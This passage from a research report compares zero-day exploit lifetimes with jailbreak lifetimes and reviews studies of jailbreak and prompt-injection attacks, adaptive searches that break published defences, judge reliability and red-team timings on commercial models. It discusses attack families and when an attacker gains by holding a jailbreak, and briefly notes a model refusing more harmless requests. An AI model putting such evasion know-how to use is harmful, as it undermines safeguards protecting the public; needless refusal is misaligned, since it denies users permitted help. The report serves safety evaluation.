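Software exploits are the closest comparison for which researchers have examined a private stockpile. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw for which no public fix exists. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, draws on records of 207 exploits for such flaws from a private research group code-named BUSBY. Some of the group's members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. The records covered 2002 to 2016 and left out another 20 to 30 exploits too sensitive to share. Three analysts searched public sources for signs that someone else had disclosed each flaw.

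Ablon and Bogart had a usable discovery date and a clear disclosure status for 127 of the exploits. Many of the flaws were still secret, so they used survival analysis, which can include flaws that have not yet been disclosed. They estimated a mean of 6.9 years between discovery by BUSBY and public disclosure by someone else, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter of the exploits became public within 1.5 years, and a quarter stayed secret for more than 9.5 years. The risk of disclosure looked roughly constant over time, which is the condition for describing secrecy with a half-life.

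Ablon and Bogart also report that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.8% of the stockpile in a year, which is lower than their survival figures imply. At a constant risk, a mean life of 6.9 years implies that 13.5% of exploits become public in a year, and losing a quarter in 1.5 years implies about 17%. The gap probably comes from how they calculated the 5.8%. It is a median across years, so years with unusually many disclosures have little effect on it, and the stockpile includes exploits of unknown status and some that a code revision had already disabled.

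*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found higher rates. Of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, 12.7% had been reported by at least two independent parties. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser (195 of 1,798) and 21.9% for the Android operating system (77 of 352), but only two of 57 for the encryption library OpenSSL. The paper's first version gave higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it counted duplicates that Google's own testing software generated automatically.

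The two studies differ mainly in what they count:

| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Chosen by a skilled private team for use in exploits | Reported to the software's maker |
| Event counted | Someone else makes the flaw public | A second party reports the same flaw |
| Period observed | Up to 14 years | From the first report until the fix |
| Rate within 90 days | 0.87% | 9.5% (Chrome), 20.2% (Android) |
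| Rate within a year | 5.76% | 10.8% to 21.9% |

Reported flaws are likely to be easier to find than those a specialist team selects, and many people search Chrome and Android for flaws. Both studies also miss some rediscoveries. Few people report a flaw after the software's maker has fixed it, so Herr and colleagues expect their rates to be too low. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the RAND study measures how often secret flaws become public, but critics of government stockpiles mostly want to know how often an adversary finds the same flaw and keeps it secret.

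The yearly figures are much closer if the RAND rate comes from the survival analysis instead, since 13.5% and 17% both fall within Herr and colleagues' range, but the 90-day rates remain far apart. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, which suggests people were often looking in the same place at the same time. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL went unnoticed for three years before two teams found it within days of each other.

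The RAND figures are the better guide to a jailbreak that an attacker has kept secret, while the figures from Herr and colleagues are closer to one that a tester has reported but the developer has not yet fixed.

The 6.9-year figure probably overstates the useful life of even secret exploits. The researchers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed said that most of their exploits stopped working because the software changed, and less often because someone else found the flaw, but the survival analysis left out exploits lost to code changes. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, a critic from the industry, put the average shelf life closer to one year, with a range of one month to three years. Exploits that BUSBY had bought from outsiders lasted 1.4 years on average.

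The timing model's result depends heavily on the mean life assumed for a jailbreak. A jailbreak with a mean life of 6.9 years would be worth holding for six and a half years, while one with a mean life of one year would be worth holding for less than eight months.

There is some evidence that attackers can use software exploits without losing them. None of the researchers Ablon and Bogart spoke to believed that a customer's use had exposed an exploit, although they seldom knew how customers used their exploits. Axelrod and Iliev used 312 days, the average duration of a zero-day attack, as their benchmark for stealth, according to the security news site Threatpost. Keeping exploits ready also costs money. A later RAND report estimated that maintaining at least five working cyber weapons would cost $125 million to $375 million over five years, or roughly $5 million to $15 million per weapon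 per year. Maintaining a jailbreak is presumably far cheaper, but its holder still has to check that it works, and every check on a hosted model gives the developer a chance to see it.

### How jailbreaks differ from software exploits

The developer of a hosted model can fix it for everyone at once. Software makers depend on users to install updates, and research cited by Allodi and colleagues found that patching 90% of vulnerable systems can take more than six months. A software exploit can therefore keep earning money after it is exposed, while a jailbreak for a hosted model may become useless within days of a fix. Developers also change their models and classifiers for other reasons, and these changes can disable methods they have never seen, just as code revisions can disable unknown software exploits. No developer can patch a downloaded open-weight model, so someone who uses a jailbreak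 on one doesn't risk losing it and has no reason to save it for later use on the same model.

Monitoring is also much easier for the developer of a hosted model than for a software maker. An exploit runs on the victim's machine, where the software maker usually can't see it, but every use of a jailbreak on a hosted model passes through the developer's computers. Better monitoring lowers *S*, the chance that a method survives use. By Axelrod and Iliev's rule, the wider gap between *P* and *S* gives holders more reason to wait. Safeguards that block methods nobody has used yet lower *P* as well, which reduces the reward for waiting. If a developer improves its monitoring and then sees fewer attacks, part of the fall may come from attackers holding back.

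Jailbreaks are probably easier to rediscover. The UK AI Security Institute's testers had an attack on Fable 5 working within hours, while BUSBY's researchers took a median of 22 days to turn a known flaw into a working exploit. Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a hosted model, and many researchers work on the same weaknesses. *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025) urges academics to stop producing slightly better attacks on known vulnerabilities. A secret method that resembles published ones is therefore unlikely to last long. One that depends on a new kind of weakness might last much longer. So might software that splits a harmful job among several AI agents, because each request can look harmless.

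Transfer between models helps the attacker. Language models share many weaknesses, whereas an exploit for one browser seldom works on another. ML Safety Newsletter's *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation* describes attacks that researchers built using a small open model and that worked on GPT-5 for 53% of harmful goals. An attacker can develop such attacks offline, where the target's developer can't see the work. However, transfer between two models that exist today is weak evidence of transfer to next year's models, because that depends on safeguards that the developer hasn't built yet.

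These differences suggest that a jailbreak for a well-defended hosted model lasts much less than 6.9 years. They don't show whether it lasts more than three months, the point at which the timing model switches from immediate use to waiting.

### Faster bug-finding in 2026

The software figures are out of date. Ablon and Bogart's data end in 2016, before AI systems could search code for serious flaws. In early April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, to check their own software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, reports that these organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Herr and colleagues' dataset, which covers far less software, has about 2,600 from nine years.

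Someone else is now more likely to find a hidden flaw, so exploit holders have more reason to use their exploits rather than save them. But a flaw stays usable until its maker fixes it and users install the fix, and Anthropic says that checking, disclosing and patching flaws has become the bottleneck. Exploits could therefore stop being secret long before they stop being useful. Anthropic also expected many other AI companies to have similar models within six to 12 months. Attackers with such a model could easily replace a lost exploit, which is another reason not to save one. None of this measures a change in exploit lifetimes, and I know of no survival study like RAND's that covers 2026.

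Automated jailbreaking could change the timing in the same way. An attacker who can generate a new method in an afternoon loses little if one is discovered through use. The system that generates the methods would then be harder to replace than any single jailbreak, and its owner could keep it secret while using the jailbreaks freely.

### What is known about jailbreak lifetimes

There appears to be no published half-life for jailbreaks, and no rediscovery rate comparable to those for software. The 12 months and two months in the examples are illustrations. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* has no measurements for jailbreaks either. The only lifetime it gives is the RAND study's median of about five years for software exploits.

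The nearest substitute is 0DIN's count of how many of its catalogue entries worked on each of Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. If every entry that worked on one model had also worked on the model before it, 70% of the entries that worked on Opus 4.7 still worked on Opus 4.8, and 12% of those still worked on Fable 5. Under the timing model, waiting is the better choice at 70%, but at 12% it makes sense only if the new model is worth more than eight times as much to the attacker as the old one.

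These percentages are a poor guide to how well secret methods would survive. Fable 5's new safeguards may have made the second step unusually steep. Developers can also train their classifiers on attacks they know about, so a method no developer has seen would probably survive better than the catalogued ones did, though a new safeguard can block it by chance.

How long a jailbreak keeps working also depends on which company's model it targets. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on government testing of AI models, the speaker attributes recent improvements in safeguards more to effort and investment than to smarter models. Old methods can keep working where a company makes little effort, and according to the essay, some new models are still vulnerable to very common jailbreaks. A single half-life for all jailbreaks would hide these differences between companies.

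Researchers who wanted to measure the lifetime of secret methods directly would have to do for jailbreaks what RAND did with BUSBY's records. They would need a set of jailbreaks that the developer had never seen, and they would have to record when each was found and retest them all after every update. Government testers are well placed to find such jailbreaks, but they report them to developers and help to fix them, so the methods are no longer secret. Retesting on a hosted model would also expose the methods to the developer's monitoring, which could shorten the lifetimes being measured.

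## Experiments that compare standard attacks with stronger ones

Researchers cannot test a defence against methods that attackers keep secret, but they can use other attacks it has not been tested against as a substitute. They score the defence on attacks its developers already knew about, then on the substitutes. The gap between the two scores gives an idea of how much a test on known attacks can miss.

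An early example, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), used people as the stronger attack. Automated attacks that sent one message had single-digit percentage success rates against the defences studied. Human testers who could hold a conversation with the model succeeded on more than 70% of harmful requests.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) made the same kind of comparison for 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, achieved rates above 90% against most of the defences.

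Only two of the 12 tests involved jailbreaks. One tested a defence that adds a carefully tuned instruction to the prompt, and the other tested a defence that trains the model on examples of attacks. The strongest attack succeeded 98% of the time against the first defence and 100% against the second. The other ten tests involved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent acts against its user. These results are less directly relevant to misuse, because the user is the victim, but attackers search for both kinds of attack in much the same way.

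Each automated attack ran in a loop that proposed attempts, scored them and revised the most promising ones. In one version, the attacking model read the method section of the defence's own paper, then made five attempts in each of 32 sessions per test case, learning from its scores. In another, a language model rewrote earlier attempts, with a limit of 800 queries per scenario. The team also ran a contest for human attackers, with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

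The table gives the results of the 800-query search against two 2025 models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel tasks. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with the benchmark.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
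| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard (filters out suspicious text) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (reruns the agent without the user's request) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. An evaluator who used only that attack could not have told any of these defences apart, and would have missed the search's 75% success rate on the undefended model. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard cut the fixed attack's success rate from 30% to zero, but it cut the search's rate only from 100% to 71%. It also reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

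In the scenarios it broke, the search needed few queries, with a median of 13 to 110 before the first success, depending on the model and defence. Nasr and colleagues looked through its attempts and noticed no strategy that was completely new to the literature or the internet. An attack can therefore be untested against a particular defence even if every idea in it is public.

These experiments measure whether a defence can be broken, but provide little information about how difficult that would be for an attacker. The team deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, and when it attacked a filter, its search could use the filter's confidence score. Someone attacking a hosted model would usually see only the answer or the refusal, and might lose their account before making a hundred attempts.

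### Training on known attacks

Developers often respond to an attack by training the next model on it, which makes the attack a poor test of that model, as Google DeepMind found with Gemini. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, hid instructions in emails and calendar entries and checked whether the model sent the user's private data, such as a passport number, to the attacker. A set of 1,799 prompts with attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% on Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist such attacks.

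The team then built new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself. The best one succeeded in 94.6% of test conversations when it used the calendar and 53.6% when it used email. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without these tests.

The 18% and the 94.6% come from different test sets. The first is an average over five tools and three kinds of private data, while the second is the highest attack success rate in one scenario. A fairer comparison is between the trained model and Gemini 2.0 in the same email and calendar scenarios, where the same type of attack succeeded against Gemini 2.0 almost every time. Training lowered the success rate by 46 percentage points for email and by five for the calendar. Google's training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain much of the difference.

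Building a highly successful attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the smaller model used in most of the tests, cost less than $10 for two of the three attack types. All of these figures are for the model without the guardrails that Google adds to its products.

Revising an attack for a particular defence can make it weaker. The team tried three types of attack on eight add-on defences for Gemini 2.0, and in eight of the 24 combinations the revised attack did worse than one built for the undefended model. A filter that blocks odd-looking text let through 99.8% of the best unrevised attack but only 75% of the best revised one. The team suspects that some defences give the search for attacks poor feedback without making the model any safer. An evaluator therefore needs to run both kinds of attack and combine the results with the worst-case formula.

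Some defences still stopped most attacks. One classifier compares the agent's action with what the user asked for, and the best revised attack got past it only 3% of the time, up from 0.4% before revision. Adding a warning to Gemini 2.5's prompt cut the attack success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. Shi and colleagues caution that both defences probably suit this simple test, in which the attacker only needs the agent to take one extra action.

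Training a model on a narrow set of attacks can also make it more vulnerable to others. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on attacks from an automated attacker that kept reusing two templates. Training helped on average, even against fixed attacks the model had not seen, but the success rate of one unseen family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. A search attack still succeeded 40% of the time after training, down from 57.5%.

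The same paper compares fixed and adaptive attacks on several existing defences. On Qwen3-4B, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the best adaptive attack. Adaptive attacks succeeded as much as 50% of the time against some defences that had looked strong against fixed ones. On a second small model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The choice of cases may explain part of the difference. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive ones, which take more resources to run, used a subset of 40 that the team describes as vulnerable. With 40 cases, a result of 50% has a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 65%.

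He and colleagues also propose their own defence, which trains the model on a varied set of attacks and teaches it to check each action against the user's request. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than 10% of the time. This suggests that the gap can be small when a developer prepares for varied attacks, but most of the defences that Nasr's team broke had also done well in their developers' own tests.

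### Attack families on Claude models

Tests of commercial models are a better guide to present risk than tests of academic add-ons. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in June 2026 and later added Fable 5.1. The tests used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An open-weight model without refusal training served as the attacker, and no human expert took part. In the revised study, an attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful.

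| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| A single persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Repeated rewriting after each refusal | 7.7% (partial) | 4.7% (partial) | not run |
| Tree search, which develops several rewordings at once | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

The success rates in the first row are too low for a fair comparison with those in the last row. Franco tried six disguises on each request and divided the successes by the total number of tries, whereas tree search could try many times on a request, and each request counted only once. Counted per request, the fixed disguises succeeded on at most 1.0% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5. These rates are still far below those for tree search, so testing with only fixed attacks would have missed most of what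 an automated attacker could do with published techniques.

Tree search had the highest overall rate against all three models, but other families did better in some categories. On requests about crime and fraud, tree search did best against Opus 4.8 (11.5%), while persuasion did best against Fable 5.1 (15.7%). On cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, repeated rewriting reached 18.5%, compared with 11.4% for tree search. A tester who used only one family would have understated the risk in at least one of these cases.

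A family of attacks that fails against one version of a model can work against the next. Persuasion barely worked on Fable 5 but worked better on Fable 5.1, and a tester with a limited budget might reasonably have dropped it before Fable 5.1 came out. The attacking model also changed between the two rounds of testing, so Franco trusts the direction of the change more than its size.

Fable 5's lower rate under tree search may partly reflect empty responses, which the model gave to 44% of the attempts in the matched comparison, covering tree search and persuasion. Among the tree-search attempts it did answer, 9.7% succeeded, close to the 10.1% for Opus 4.8. An attacker who found a way to avoid the empty responses might therefore do about as well on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8. This assumes that the unanswered requests were no harder than the answered ones, which the study does not establish. Under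 persuasion, Fable 5 was much more resistant than Opus 4.8 even when it answered.

### More attempts and more skilled attackers

An attacker can sometimes succeed just by repeating a request. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, without any jailbreak. None succeeded on a single try. When they sent each request 100 times, a judge model counted at least one success for half of the requests, although some of the answers were incoherent or off topic.

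How fast the rate grows depends on how the difficulty is spread across requests. If request *x* has a chance *p(x)* of succeeding on each independent try, the share of requests broken after *N* tries is

mean over x of [ 1 − (1 − p(x))^N ]

Suppose a single try has a 1% chance of success, averaged across requests. If every request has that same chance, about 63% of them will have succeeded at least once after 100 tries each. If one request in 100 always works and the rest never do, only 1% will have succeeded after 100 tries. The single-try success rate is the same in both cases, so an analyst cannot use it to determine what a persistent attacker would achieve.

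Several studies have fitted a power law to results from best-of-N jailbreaking, in which the attacker keeps making random changes to a request until the model complies. If the power law holds, each tenfold increase in tries cuts the share of requests that still fail by the same factor. For example, if 80% of requests still fail after ten tries and 40% after 100, then 20% should still fail after 1,000.

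Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, found that the exponent drifts as the number of tries grows. In Biroli's model, the difficulty of requests follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. With many tries, the share of unbroken requests falls roughly as *N^(−ν)*, where

ν ≈ ln(z) / σ²

Here *z* is the number of tries relative to what a typical request needs, and *σ* measures how much difficulty varies. Because *ν* rises with the number of tries, the unbroken share falls faster and faster. A fixed power law fitted to a short test will therefore tend to underestimate what a long attack achieves. In the example, fewer than 20% of requests would remain unbroken after 1,000 tries.

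Biroli's five-parameter model, fitted to results from at most 100 changes per request, predicted the results at 10,000 changes on language models with 3 billion to 9 billion parameters. This supports extrapolating a hundredfold for one method on small open models, but not for attacks that learn from refusals, which Biroli explicitly excludes. Most of the experiments also altered the language model's internal representation of the text, which users of a hosted model can't do, though a check with ordinary character changes showed the same structure.

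Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address the related problem of a developer who can test thousands of queries but expects millions after release. They estimate the chance that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolate from the highest estimates. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Such a forecast is reasonable if later queries resemble the tested ones, but it no longer applies when a new jailbreak changes the queries.

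Extra tries seem to help less for attacks that do learn from refusals. The search by Nasr's team usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. In Franco's original results, more than half of the successful tree searches against Fable 5 succeeded at the first step. But that search was limited to three steps, so it is weak evidence about an attacker who works for a week. Nasr's team thinks that several independent searches would do better than one long one.

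Skill matters as well as persistence. The search and the contest had 29 scenarios in common. At least one participant succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The success rate of individual submissions ranged from almost zero to 43.7%. In one pair of challenges it was higher with a filter (23.8%) than without one (9.3%), which suggests that the rate depended heavily on who took part and how they learned. The average over all participants is therefore a poor guide to the success rate of specialists, who are the most likely to hold undisclosed methods.

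*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) used AI models as attackers to measure how an attacker's skill affects its success. In more than 500 pairings of attacker and target, stronger models made better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Franco's attacking model had only 32 billion parameters, so the rates for Fable 5 are probably too low for an attacker with a better model. The paper's scaling curve can help predict what happens when a stronger model runs a similar attack, but it doesn't cover different kinds of attack or people who are better at finding them.

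### When a success rate is too high

The errors described so far make systems look safer than they are. Success rates can also exaggerate the danger, and the most common cause is the judge.

One attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested translates a harmful request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu, and translates the answer back into English. They ran it on Vicuna, another small open model, with 50 requests. The attack succeeded on all 50 according to the simplest judge, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

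A second judge, a language model, decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score for an answer that isn't a refusal is

(s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal scores zero, and any answer that scores above 0.5 counts as a success, such as one rated 4 on both scales, which scores 0.75. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna answers the researchers reviewed, the model had only translated the request back into English. Such an answer isn't a refusal, but a judge might rate it 1 on both scales, which would also score zero. By this standard, the attack succeeded on three of the 50 requests.

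Across all three models in the study, the rates were 96.0% and 2.7%. An analyst who expects 200 attempts a year would predict 192 working bypasses from the first rate and about five from the second, so the estimates of misuse loss would differ by a factor of about 36.

A judge that looks stricter doesn't always give a lower success rate. An attack that wraps the request in science fiction succeeded in none of 150 cases according to a trained classifier, but in 56 according to the judge model. No human labels were available to show which was right.

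Even with a panel of judges, the measured success rate can depend heavily on how many must agree. For the same answers, Opus 4.8's success rate for tree search and persuasion combined was 10.39% when one vote from Franco's five judges was enough and 1.37% when all five had to agree. The number of votes required also determined whether Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.1 looked weaker. Judges can also miss successes. In a small sample of confirmed successes against Fable 5.1, about a fifth opened with something like a refusal or a caution and then supplied what the attacker wanted, so a judge that read only the opening would have missed them.

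The result also depends on how many answers each attack may submit. On Vicuna, repeated rewriting beat the science-fiction attack by 32 percentage points when it could produce up to 25 answers and the science-fiction attack could produce only one. When each could produce up to five, and the rewriting attack had fewer separate searches, the rewriting attack lost by 50 points.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each must measure its quantity accurately. They say that failing the first condition is like running a medical trial that compares three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one. The comparison by He of 420 ordinary cases with 40 vulnerable ones has a similar flaw, and so does any comparison of success rates after one try with success rates after 100.

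A pooled rate also depends on the mix of requests in the dataset. About a fifth of Franco's requests fall into a category that covers medical, legal and financial advice, market manipulation and psychological manipulation. Tree search succeeded on 5.0% of all requests to Fable 5, but on only four of about 725 cybersecurity requests, or 0.6%. An insurer that covers losses from hacking would overestimate the relevant rate about ninefold by using the pooled figure. For Fable 5.1, the pooled rate underestimates success on requests for help with psychological manipulation, where tree search and persuasion together succeeded on 45.6% of attempts.

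Finally, a harmful answer may be of little use to an attacker, so a real bypass can add almost nothing to the misuse loss, as with the Amazon technique. The judges in these studies assess the text, but nobody checks whether the instructions work or could have been found with a search engine. One of Franco's confirmed successes is a general explanation of how to exploit a buffer overflow, a type of flaw that security textbooks cover in detail.

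### What the gaps imply for undisclosed methods

The gaps vary too much to serve as a correction factor. Adapting the attack raised the best success rate from 0.4% to 3% against one of Google's classifiers, and from zero to 89% against MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro. No multiplier can correct an initial rate of zero. The gap also depends on how weak the original test was, so a developer who starts with a poor set of known attacks will have a large gap even if the defence is no worse than anyone else's.

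The largest gaps probably overstate the effect of an undisclosed method on a well-defended commercial system. Many of the academic defences are a single small classifier or a few added instructions, and the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to beat each one. A hosted commercial model has several layers of protection. In Franco's study, the gap for Fable 5 was much smaller, about five percentage points, even without the monitoring and output filters of a full production system.

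In another respect, the experiments understate the problem. Their stronger attacks are mostly published techniques that a program adapts to the target, while someone who keeps a method secret may have found a weakness that such a program would miss. Against Fable 5, for example, tree search succeeded on only 0.6% of cybersecurity requests, but the UK AI Security Institute's testers, who used different questions and faced the launch safeguards, had a working attack within hours.

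## Results from closed testing by developers and government institutes

Closed testing gives outsiders their closest view of undisclosed attack methods. A developer lets a government institute or a specialist firm attack a system in private and report what works. The attack stays secret, but the developer or the testers often publish that it worked, what kinds of request it covered and how long it took to find, which criminals don't do for their own attacks. If a small government team can find a working attack in an afternoon, a criminal group of similar skill could probably find one too, although they work under different conditions.

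### Ten minutes and seven hours

In its December 2025 trends report, the UK AI Security Institute said that an expert took 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for biological requests on one leading system and more than seven hours on another. The two attacks worked about equally well.

The comparison shows that a developer can make an expert's job much harder, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. If an expert has a constant chance of success per hour on each system, then with only one search on each, an observed ratio of 42 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true ratio from about 1.1 to 1,600. The calculation also assumes that the expert did the same kind of work both times, but the expert applied an existing method to the first system and had to invent one for the second. If a hobbyist had posted a working method for the second system the day before the test, both results might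 have been 10 minutes.

Two systems are also too few to establish an industry-wide trend, and the UK AI Security Institute's other results vary widely. Jailbreaks were often much easier to find for requests outside biology, and some malicious requests needed no jailbreak. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

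The institute had also found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, but how strongly this predicts success against the next system depends on how many it tested. If it tested ten, the 95% lower limit on the chance of success against another similar system would be 74%, and if it tested 30, the limit would be 90%. The institute has studied more than 30 systems, but it may have attacked the safeguards of only some of them.

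### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

The institute's tests in 2026 focused more on hacking. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step agentic tasks. A single search that succeeds after six hours is compatible with an average search time of anywhere from under two hours to about 240 hours, so the figure gives only a rough idea of the effort needed.

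OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, so the six hours apply to an earlier version. The institute could not check how well the final version held up because the system it received had a configuration problem.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) contains two results for the next model that seem to contradict each other. The first comes from OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on one A100 chip. OpenAI then tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps. With the blocking off, the model solved 83.0% of tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, an attacker using the jailbreak solved 10.0%. After OpenAI added more protections, the same jailbreak solved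 none.

The second result comes from the UK institute, which tested the safeguards over several rounds while OpenAI improved them. In every round, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests, often within hours. With some of these jailbreaks, the model carried out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, with no apparent loss of ability. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak the institute reported. The institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

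Both results can be correct, because the zero success rate applies to one attack after OpenAI had blocked it. A developer that keeps adding protections until a test attack fails will always end with a zero success rate for that attack, however many other jailbreaks exist. The result does show that the fix works, and anyone who had found the same jailbreak independently can probably no longer use it.

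An analyst would learn more from how long testers need to find the next attack after each fix. If few attacks remain, each search should take longer than the last. OpenAI does not give a time for each round, but testers often found attacks within hours, which suggests that they were not close to running out of attacks to find. The comparison also suggests that computing time is a poor measure of how thoroughly a developer has searched. However, the safeguards kept changing between rounds, so the launch version was probably stronger than the versions in which the institute found its jailbreaks.

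OpenAI's figures for its monitoring system help explain how a universal jailbreak can last through a long task. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the system flagged 94.8% of those about biology and 80.6% of those about hacking. A jailbreak that disguises the first harmful step of a task well enough will probably disguise the later steps too. The task would then escape notice more often than if the system missed 19.4% of hacking steps at random, which would let a task with five harmful steps through about once in 3,600 attempts. OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that work on a single task, because an attacker might need a new one for each of dozens to hundreds of turns.

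The table lists the times that the UK institute needed, including its earlier result for Claude Fable 5.

| System | Type of request | Time to a working attack |
|---|---|---|
| First system in the trends report | Biological | 10 minutes, with a public method |
| Second system in the trends report | Biological | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 | Cyber | Often within hours, in every round |
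| Claude Fable 5 | Cyber | A few hours for single questions, about two more days for longer tasks (unreliable) |

The rows can't be used to rank the systems, since the requests, the testers' access and the standard of success all differed. They all show roughly the same scale of effort, hours or days of expert work. Even at $500 an hour, seven hours would cost $3,500, far less than the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow the novices in their model. An organised group would probably have more trouble finding a willing expert than paying one.

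### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It was the company's first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its risk framework. OpenAI's announcement *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the previous generation.

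The way OpenAI built the set exaggerates the improvement. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacking models were told to write prompts that would jailbreak earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts in the same evaluation, while Astra refused 97.3%. Prompts written to beat Astra would probably lower its score too, as happened to Gemini 2.5 when Google's researchers built new attacks against it.

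Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra. This makes the test harder to pass by memorising known attacks, but the published score combines both halves. Even if all of Astra's failures on cyber prompts involved the unfamiliar attacker, it would still have refused 83% of that attacker's cyber prompts.

A model can also raise its score by refusing more of everything. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of harmful biology requests, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests it refused also rose, from 1% to 4.7%. Most of the gain on harmful requests is probably real, since it was much larger than the rise in mistaken refusals. OpenAI notes that some of the higher scores for GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse.

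The 91.5% result is for the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the product. When OpenAI tested the whole system, known attacks again did much worse than new ones. Neither cyber jailbreaks from earlier reports nor systematic variations on established attacks produced any qualifying exploits on the ExploitBench benchmark. But automated searches for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against them and continued testing. An analyst who saw only the results for old jailbreaks and their variations would have concluded that no jailbreak worked.

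OpenAI says one part of this search took 200,000 GPU-hours. That figure is not comparable with the 700,000 for GPT-5.6 because it excludes the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI also says its attackers had become more efficient.

Four private firms also attacked Astra's safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies prohibit while leaving the model able to do the task. The four firms that tested GPT-5.6 did report problems, which OpenAI says it fixed before launch, so Astra's result may indicate progress. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had also published how many hours the firms spent and how many weaker attacks they found. The red-teaming section of Astra's system card lists no test by the UK institute, which had broken GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round of testing.

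### GPT-6.2 Astra

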